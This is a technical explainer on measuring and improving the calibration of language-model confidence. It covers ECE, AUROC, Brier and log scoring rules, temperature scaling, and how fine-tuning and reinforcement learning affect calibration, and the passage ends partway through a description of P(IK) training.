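# Calibration Methods for Language Model Confidence, and Whether Calibrated Models Act on It

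## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Some of its answers to factual questions are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as smoothly as the right ones. Research on calibration tries to give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

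Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Sampling confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with the answer given. Verbal confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". These methods can give quite different values for the same model and question. The measures below work with all three because they need only a list of confidences and a list of outcomes, though phrases must first be converted to numbers.

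### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers turn out to be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated the condition for neural networks that sort inputs into classes, and it carries over to answers directly:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is defined over a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but not on tax law. It also describes only how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, not whether the model acts in line with that confidence.

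No finite test can check the condition exactly, because too few answers share any one precise value of confidence. The usual way round this is to sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare, within each group, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

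Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Zero is the best value. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, gets 12 of them right, and gives only three different values of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The ECE is (10/20) × 0.1 + (5/20) × 0.2 + (5/20) × 0 = 0.10. The model is overconfident in the answers it rates at 0.9 and underconfident in those it rates at 0.4.

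The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the answers at 0.9 with those at 0.4 gives a group of 15 answers with an average confidence of 11/15. Since 11 of the 15 are correct, the ECE falls to 0, although the model hasn't changed. This happens because overconfidence in one of the original groups cancels underconfidence in the other.

The choice of groups also affects the ECE of real models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to state its confidence from 0 to 100 in its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With groups of equal width, the ECE was 0.082 for 10 groups, 0.095 for 15 and 0.102 for 20. With 10 groups that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051. The highest ECE is twice the lowest, although the answers and confidences are the same. The ECE varies this much because the model gave one of just three confidence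 values for 83% of its answers, so a small shift in a boundary can move a large block of answers into another group.

Papers also group predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used 10 groups with equal numbers of predictions. A difference of two or three hundredths between ECE figures from two papers may therefore be due only to the grouping.

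Small samples also introduce error into calibration measurements. If a perfectly calibrated model gives five answers with confidence 0.6, the share that are correct will differ from 0.6 by about 0.17 on average, through chance alone. Dividing the data into many small groups therefore makes a good model look miscalibrated, while using a few large groups hides real errors. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in experiments that the number of groups that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size.

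### Discrimination

Users also want confidence to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This property is called discrimination, and a model can be calibrated without it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Weather forecasters have long known that forecasts that only repeat the historical frequency for the date are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability widely instead of concentrating it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes this point and describes the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

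The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

The 20 answers in the example include 12 correct and 8 incorrect, which makes 96 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A pair scores 1 point if the correct answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two tie. Each of the 8 correct answers at 0.9 ranks above 6 incorrect answers and ties with 2, for 8 × 7 = 56 points. Each of the 3 correct answers at 0.4 ranks above 4 and ties with 2, for 3 × 5 = 15 points. The single correct answer at 0.2 ties with 4, for 2 points. The total is 73 out of 96, an AUROC of 0.76. If the model gave all 20 answers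 a confidence of 0.6, every pair would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. At confidence 0.9, each of the 8 correct answers contributes 0.1² and each of the 2 incorrect ones contributes 0.9², for a total of 1.70. The answers at 0.4 add 1.40 and those at 0.2 add 0.80. The sum is 3.90, and dividing by the 20 answers gives a score of 0.195.

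Here are the same 20 answers with three different sets of confidences:

| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.195 |
| Corrected to the true rates: 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The constant 0.6 has a better ECE than the original confidences but a worse Brier score. The Brier ranking is the right one, because only the original confidences carry information about which answers are correct.

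*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) splits a mean score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the original confidences, this gives 0.195 = 0.015 − 0.060 + 0.240. The uncertainty, 0.240, is the score of the best constant confidence. The discrimination, 0.060, is how much sorting the answers can improve on that score. The miscalibration, 0.015, is how much the model loses because its confidences are off.

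Comparing Brier scores across models or tests requires care because the uncertainty part depends only on how many answers are correct. It shrinks toward zero when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues saw this on a programming test where their smaller models failed almost every problem. Those models could easily get a low Brier score because low confidence was nearly always appropriate.

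### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is also strictly proper, which matters whenever somebody rewards a forecaster, human or machine, for its confidence. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher one. The idea comes from meteorology. Brier (1950) was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their probabilities, according to the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

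The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the probability that the answer is correct, and let r be the confidence reported. With probability q the penalty is (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − q it is r². The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (r − q)² is zero only when r = q. So the best report is the true probability, and the penalty for any other report grows with the square of its distance from that probability.

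A rule that uses the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, instead of the squared difference, lacks this property. If q is 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.40. Forecasters can therefore lower their expected penalty by exaggerating their confidence.

Most tests score a model by counting errors. If the score depends only on whether confidence is above or below one half, a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence, but 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same score. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

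The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic rule:

penalty = −log r if the answer is correct, −log(1 − r) if it is not

The expected log loss is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (r − q) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so again the only minimum is at r = q. Log loss is also the standard loss for training neural networks, where it is called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

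The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule (with natural logarithms). At confidence 1, the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the logarithmic rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something very improbable but possible.

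The objection matters in practice for verbal confidence. Dai and Wang found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and that only 79% of those answers were correct. Its average logarithmic penalty would be infinite, regardless of its other answers. The Brier score stays finite in such cases, so it is more convenient for evaluation and for use in training rewards.

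### Temperature scaling

Miscalibrated confidence often needs no retraining, only a small correction afterwards. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that the results add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every logit z by a single positive number T, the temperature:

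probability of option k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. A larger T pulls the probabilities toward equality, which helps an overconfident model, and a smaller T pushes them toward the top option. The option with the largest logit stays on top at any temperature, so accuracy stays the same. One finds T by minimising the average logarithmic penalty on labelled questions kept apart from the test. (Users of language models also know temperature as a setting for how random the generated text should be. The formula is the same, but there the user picks T by hand.)

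Temperature scaling works remarkably well for such a crude method. Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, and the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. In their tests, more flexible corrections with many fitted numbers usually did no better and sometimes did far worse. However, they assumed that the labelled data and the test data came from the same distribution, and a temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another.

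*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that a single best T exists if the model gets at least one labelled example wrong. If the model gets none wrong, which is a real risk when the labelled set is small, fitting drives T toward zero and every confidence toward 1.

Confidence is often computed from a single yes/no score s, such as the difference between the logits for "correct" and "incorrect", using the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Temperature scaling replaces s with s/T. Because T is positive, a higher score still gives a higher confidence, so the ranking of answers stays the same. AUROC depends only on how correct answers rank against incorrect ones, so it cannot change. Temperature scaling does change ECE, which depends on the confidence values themselves.

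In the example of 20 answers, T = 1.5 changes the confidences 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.81, 0.43 and 0.28. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.07, and the AUROC remains 73/96. Dividing s by T never changes its sign, so no temperature can raise the confidence of 0.4 above 0.5, even though 60% of the answers given that confidence are correct. Platt scaling, an older, related method, can raise it above 0.5 because it also adds a fitted constant to the score.

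With more than two options, the guarantee about AUROC no longer strictly holds, because the top option's confidence after scaling depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the others. Suppose one question has probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. At T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.69, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

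### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

All of these measures need a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. How hard these are to get depends on the kind of question. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt lists the options, usually labeled with letters, and the model replies with one letter. The letter is a single token, so the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" directly give a distribution over the possible answers, and a program can check the reply against the answer key.

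In open-ended question answering, a model's probability for an answer is spread over the many ways of phrasing it. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a reader but different strings of tokens. Longer phrasings also tend to get lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. So a low probability for a string does not necessarily mean that the model is likely to be wrong. Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish calibration in predicting the next token from calibration in answering questions, the subject of the definitions above.

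Grading is also harder. The simplest method is to compare strings, which is how Kadavath and colleagues graded answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. String comparison rejects "NYC" when the key has "New York City", and it can accept a wrong answer that happens to contain the right word. The common alternative is to show a second language model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent.

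Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared these methods with human judgement. They removed the options from MMLU questions in five subjects, had a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model answer them, and estimated its accuracy by each method. The average difference from the human estimate was 16.8 percentage points for searching the reply for the reference answer, 8.7 points for grading by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4.5 points for grading by GPT-4. In philosophy, however, GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by only 2.3. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo for their main results to save time and money.

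Both graders are old models, but errors this large affect how to interpret the results that depend on them. ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and measured accuracy, so if a grader misjudges overall accuracy by 8.7 points, a perfectly calibrated model will show an ECE of at least 0.087.

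## Confidence read from the model's own probabilities, and how post-training changes it

Log-probability confidence takes the least extra computation of any kind, because the model already computes a probability for every token it writes. There is also good reason to expect these probabilities to be calibrated, at least before developers turn the model into a chatbot.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. The probability it gives each token is scored by the logarithmic rule, so a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each token comes next. Suppose that whenever a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, that token comes next only 60% of the time. Lowering 0.7 to 0.6 in those places, and sharing the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, would reduce the average penalty there by about 0.023.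 Training tends to find such improvements when they are easy to learn.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), proved one part of this argument: a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that adjusts confidence according to its current value, such as "wherever it is 0.7, reduce it", can lower its loss. The argument also assumes, plausibly, that pretraining removes all such errors. It would also explain why image classifiers like the one Guo and colleagues corrected are often overconfident. Their developers watch the error rate and often keep training while the loss on new data rises, whereas developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

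A base model (one with only pretraining) can have calibrated token probabilities and still be badly calibrated about whether its answers are correct. Its probabilities estimate how likely each token is to come next in text like the training text. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same misconception, a model that predicts text well will give that misconception a high probability. Calibrated token probabilities also don't provide a single probability for an answer that the model could phrase in many ways.

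### Multiple-choice questions

Lettered options avoid the phrasing problem. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested them on base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all far behind current models. The prompt gave a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and listed the options as (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The model had to supply the letter.

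In this format the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large, varied collection of tasks, and on MMLU. They were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, which has questions built around common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is a little surprising, since Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration on that test. Having the true answer among the options may improve calibration.

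Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples, which the researchers drew from the test itself, so they matched the questions unusually well. The researchers found no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks. Calibration was worse with BIG Bench's default formatting, in which an answer option can take several tokens.

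When the researchers replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers judged that it made sense for the vast majority. The likely explanation is that a model can answer ordinary multiple-choice questions by comparing the listed options, but with "none of the above" it also has to judge whether each one is correct.

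Kadavath and colleagues tested that judgment more directly with a true/false format. They turned each BIG Bench question into two items, one proposing the correct answer and one proposing a randomly chosen wrong option, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Because of this result, they tried asking the model the same question about its own answers, a method called P(True).

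### Open-ended answers and sampling

Without listed options, the obvious confidence is the probability of the full answer, which is a product over its tokens:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The probability of the exact answer string is usually far too low as a measure of the model's confidence. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" with probability 0.45, "It's Paris" with probability 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.20. It will name Paris 90% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 0.45. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer gets 0.60 and a 40-token answer gets 0.13, even if both state the same fact.

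Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes the direct penalty for length. The usual form of this average is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Lower perplexity means a more confident model. But Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, point out that perplexity is not comparable to a probability of being correct. It can rank answers, but its raw value can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

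Even when a question has fixed answer labels, a model assigns some probability to tokens that are not labels, which can make the probability of its chosen label a poor measure of confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, corrected for this by dividing the chosen label's probability by the total probability of all valid labels. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, this raised the AUROC of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.788. The correction can't be applied to open-ended questions because they have no fixed list of valid answers.

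Sampling gets around the problem by estimating the total probability of all phrasings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Draw K answers to the same question at temperature 1, so that each answer comes up as often as the model's own probabilities imply. They used K = 50.
2. Reduce each answer to a short standard form and group the answers that mean the same. For short mathematical answers a program can do this. For full sentences they used a second language model.
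3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and that group's share of the K samples as its confidence.

Replies are grouped by meaning, regardless of wording. If 33 of 50 replies to a question about the capital of Australia mean "Canberra", 14 mean "Sydney" and 3 mean "Melbourne", the answer is Canberra with confidence 0.66.

This method takes a lot of computation. A test of 1,000 questions needs 50,000 generated answers, and when the answers are full sentences, the second model also has to read them all. Drawing fewer samples reduces the computation but makes the confidence noisier. In the Canberra example, the typical sampling error is about 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.15 with 10. With a single answer, the largest group's share is always 1.

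Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of math problems. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, unlike in the multiple-choice results, where size helped.

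Pretraining does not refer to groups of answers with the same meaning, so calibration over those groups needs an explanation. The researchers argue that a model can correct its confidence in "Paris" only if it can shift probability toward or away from all answers that mean Paris, starting with the first token. To do that, it must have a good internal estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris before it starts answering. They tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. On school mathematics problems, models for which this prediction worked well also tended to be well calibrated. Two links in the theory still lack a full proof.

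The theory also predicts that calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step before answering, because the question alone often doesn't determine which answer the reasoning will reach. This happened in mathematics, where base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples.

### Why reinforcement learning makes probabilities too extreme

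Most people use models that have also had post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, one common form, trains the model on example answers with the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so the argument for calibration still applies. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

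The difference shows up in a small example. Take a set of questions that all look alike to the model, where answer A is right in 60% of cases and answer B in the other 40%. Let r be the probability that the model gives to A. Under the logarithmic loss, the best r is 0.6. Now suppose that the model instead gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

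This keeps rising until r = 1, so the best policy is to always answer A. Its log-probability confidence is then 1, while its accuracy is 0.6.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the argument. Expected reward is a linear function of the answer probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on one correct answer. A model that spreads its probability over several correct answers earns the same reward, so the paper's claim that every optimum puts all the probability on one answer is too strong. The main point still holds, because no part of the reward favours keeping probability on an alternative that might be right.

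Practical algorithms have the same tendency. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability at every update, and after many updates its probability can approach 1. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. As Xie and colleagues explain, its loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since the start of training, so nothing ties either probability to a frequency.

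Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured the combined effect in released models. They compared three base models with the versions tuned to follow instructions, using the probability of the chosen option on three multiple-choice tests. ECE rose in all nine comparisons:

| Model | Science questions (ARC-Easy) | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
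| Mistral-7B | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

Changes in accuracy don't explain the rise in calibration error. Mistral-7B got 59.6% of the MMLU questions right before tuning and 59.7% after, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.012 to 0.223.

Comparing finished models can't show which step of post-training made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer by following one base model, an earlier Mistral-7B, through two successive stages. It was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but badly miscalibrated after DPO. They measured sampling confidence, so the miscalibration affects how often the model gives each answer as well as the probabilities of single tokens.

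Reinforcement learning can also weaken discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with GRPO and found that accuracy on test problems rose steadily, while perplexity became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones to the same problem. They attribute this to GRPO in effect increasing the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers. In this average, a very wide gap in one pair can make up for the wrong order in another, whereas AUROC counts only the order.

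### Repair by temperature and by further training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and found them very miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this temperature turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71. The same temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that training had mostly scaled up the logits and left the information in them intact. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

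Post-training has become much more intensive since then. Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, and tested them on seven tasks. On four tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On the other three, the model wrote a free-form answer, and confidence was the probability that it would say "Yes" when asked whether that answer was correct. The last two columns of the table are averages over only the four label tasks, calculated from the published results for each task.

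| Version of Qwen3-4B | ECE, all 7 tasks | AUROC, all 7 tasks | ECE, 4 label tasks | Error rate, 4 label tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.165 | 0.180 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.022 | 0.113 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.139 | 0.145 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error (ECE) by almost four fifths. GRPO and DPO also lowered it a little, but the last two columns suggest that they did so by reducing the number of mistakes, while confidence stayed close to 1. Every version except the fine-tuned one has an ECE nearly equal to its error rate, as a model would if it gave every answer a confidence of 1.

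Xie and colleagues state in their summary that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their averages show a decline from the starting model only for DPO, and only in AUROC. The starting model was already so overconfident that more reinforcement learning could not make it much worse.

The training data for supervised fine-tuning covered the same seven tasks as the test, so any correction fitted on matching questions would probably have achieved some of the improvement in ECE. The rise in AUROC is more impressive, since temperature scaling could hardly have produced it. Fine-tuning on the published solutions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered accuracy on that set from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%.

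Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found the same pattern in three sizes of Qwen3, using only 500 training examples per task. For the 8-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.168 before training, 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.148 after GRPO. Accuracy, in the same order, was 80.5%, 81.3% and 83.8%. Supervised fine-tuning also gave a lower ECE than GRPO on two test sets not used in training, though for this model the difference on one of them was small (0.043 against 0.049).

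However, the two methods differed in more than the loss, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the fine-tuned models answered immediately. Two further experiments suggest that this difference matters a lot. In the first, the researchers drew 64 reasoned answers per question from the original models. In at least 94% of them, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

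They then replaced the reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. The reasoning has already determined the letter by the time the model writes it, so the letter's probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to it, not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

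### Whether one temperature is still enough

A single temperature still works well when the questions used to fit it resemble the ones it will be applied to and the model's probabilities still distinguish good answers from bad ones, but it is no longer safe to assume either condition holds.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a temperature carries over to new questions. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they chose because post-training had left them poorly calibrated. For each model they fitted one temperature on multiple-choice questions like those in the test and another on a general set of instructions and answers. These are the ECE figures on multiple-choice questions:

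| Model | No correction | Fitted on general data | Fitted on matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling works very well when the temperature is fitted on questions that match the test. When it was fitted on general data, it left two of the models worse calibrated than no correction and barely helped Mistral. Jin and colleagues conclude that developers should build calibration into training, and they propose a method for this. When the models were trained with this method on the general data, it beat the temperature fitted on that data for three of the four models on the same test. Unlike temperature scaling, the method also changes the models' answers, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

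Recent work also suggests that no single temperature suits every case. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which covers open models built to give probabilities for decisions, uses a separate temperature for each type of question. The raw probabilities of Google's Gemma 4 models were overconfident, and the correction raised the 12-billion-parameter version's overall score by 10 points. For the Qwen models the researchers trained themselves, many of the best temperatures were below 1. This means those models were underconfident, and a fixed value such as 2.5 would have made their calibration worse.

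Changing the temperature hardly helps if reinforcement learning has damaged how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On a content-moderation test by Yaldiz and colleagues, GRPO lowered the smallest model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.57, although it raised the largest model's from 0.72 to 0.77. Platt scaling cut the smallest model's ECE from 0.122 to 0.062 but left the largest model's at 0.107. Even with this correction, the smallest model's confidence would still be little better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

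## Kadavath et al.: the model judges its own answers and its own knowledge

The probability of an open-ended answer is a poor measure of confidence because it depends on the answer's wording and length. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by asking the model whether its own answer was true or false, which turns any question into a choice between two labels. They call the probability the model assigns to "true" P(True). They also trained models to predict, before writing an answer, whether they would get a question right, and call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". P(True) concerns a fact about the world, such as whether George Washington was the first president, while the right value of P(IK) depends on the model and can differ between two models given the same question.

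### P(True): asking whether an answer is true

P(True) needs no training. It takes three steps:

1. The model gets a question and writes an answer, sampled at temperature 1.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
3. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is P(True).

Probability is no longer split among alternative phrasings, because in the second prompt the model judges one fixed piece of text. Longer answers don't automatically get lower confidence either, because the confidence comes from a single label.

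The researchers tried this on five tasks. TriviaQA, arithmetic, and LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) need short answers. GSM8K (school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its reasoning) and HumanEval (Python programming problems) need long ones.

Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay close to 50%, but the 52-billion-parameter model still clearly tended to give its correct answers higher values than its incorrect ones. The paper calls this condition "zero-shot", although the prompt contained six fixed, hand-written examples of trivia, arithmetic and missing words. With 20 examples from the task, calibration became reasonably good, while AUROC changed much less. The examples therefore did roughly what temperature scaling does, moving the values to the right level without much improving their order. However, each example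 needs a true-or-false label for its proposed answer.

Newer models show the same gap between discrimination and calibration. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked chat models whether their own responses were correct and read the probability of "yes". On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.807 and an ECE of 0.219, and the larger Gemma 3 27B had 0.707 and 0.197. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, Llama's probabilities ranked its answers very well (AUROC 0.891) but were badly miscalibrated (ECE 0.352).

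Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(True) improves when the model first sees other answers it might have given. They sampled five answers to a question, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked the model whether one of them was true. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is the right answer.

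This helped significantly on all the short-answer tasks and less on GSM8K and HumanEval. The list probably helps because it shows how often the model gives each answer, the same information sampling confidence uses. Matching answers are easy to recognize in trivia but harder to recognize in code, where two correct programs may share hardly any lines. Combining twenty examples with the five samples gave the best Brier score on every task.

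### Keeping only the answers judged true

In a more practical test, the researchers compared the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 to the accuracy of all answers. The answers above 0.5 were substantially more accurate, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, which fits the common view that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

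The accuracy of the kept answers is not enough to judge the rule, because a rule can raise that accuracy by discarding many answers, including correct ones. Applied to the 20 answers used earlier to illustrate the measures, the rule would keep the ten with confidence 0.9 and raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, but it would also discard four of the twelve correct answers.

The threshold also works only if P(True) is roughly calibrated. On arithmetic without task examples, almost every answer had a P(True) above 0.5, so the threshold would have kept nearly all of them, even though the correct ones tended to score higher. Task examples did not always help. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the fixed prompt seemed to work better than 20 task examples, possibly because the answers are so long.

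### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

True/false judgments were well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice questions. A model's own answers are a harder test because its wrong answers were plausible enough for it to generate, whereas a wrong option picked at random from a multiple-choice question may be absurd. If the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the same error leads it to give that answer and then judge it true. The model also has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text it is judging, so it can't make a special allowance for its own mistakes.

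Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into correct and incorrect, whichever model judged them. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers.

The experiment shows that weaker models make mistakes that are easier to spot. It doesn't show that a model has special trouble spotting its own mistakes, which would require a comparison with answers from a different model of equal ability.

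### P(IK): predicting success before answering

A prediction made before answering is useful because it can come in time to change what happens next, for example by sending the question to a stronger model. Kadavath and colleagues defined its target as the model's success rate on the question when it samples answers at temperature 1. They trained their models to predict it as follows:

1. The model writes 30 answers to each question in the training set.
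2. A program grades the answers. For TriviaQA it compares them with the answer key.
3. Each graded answer becomes one training item made up of the question and a label. If 20 answers are right and 10 wrong, the question enters the data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know".
4. The researchers add an output head, a small extra component that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into one probability. They then train the head and the whole model together with the cross-entropy loss.

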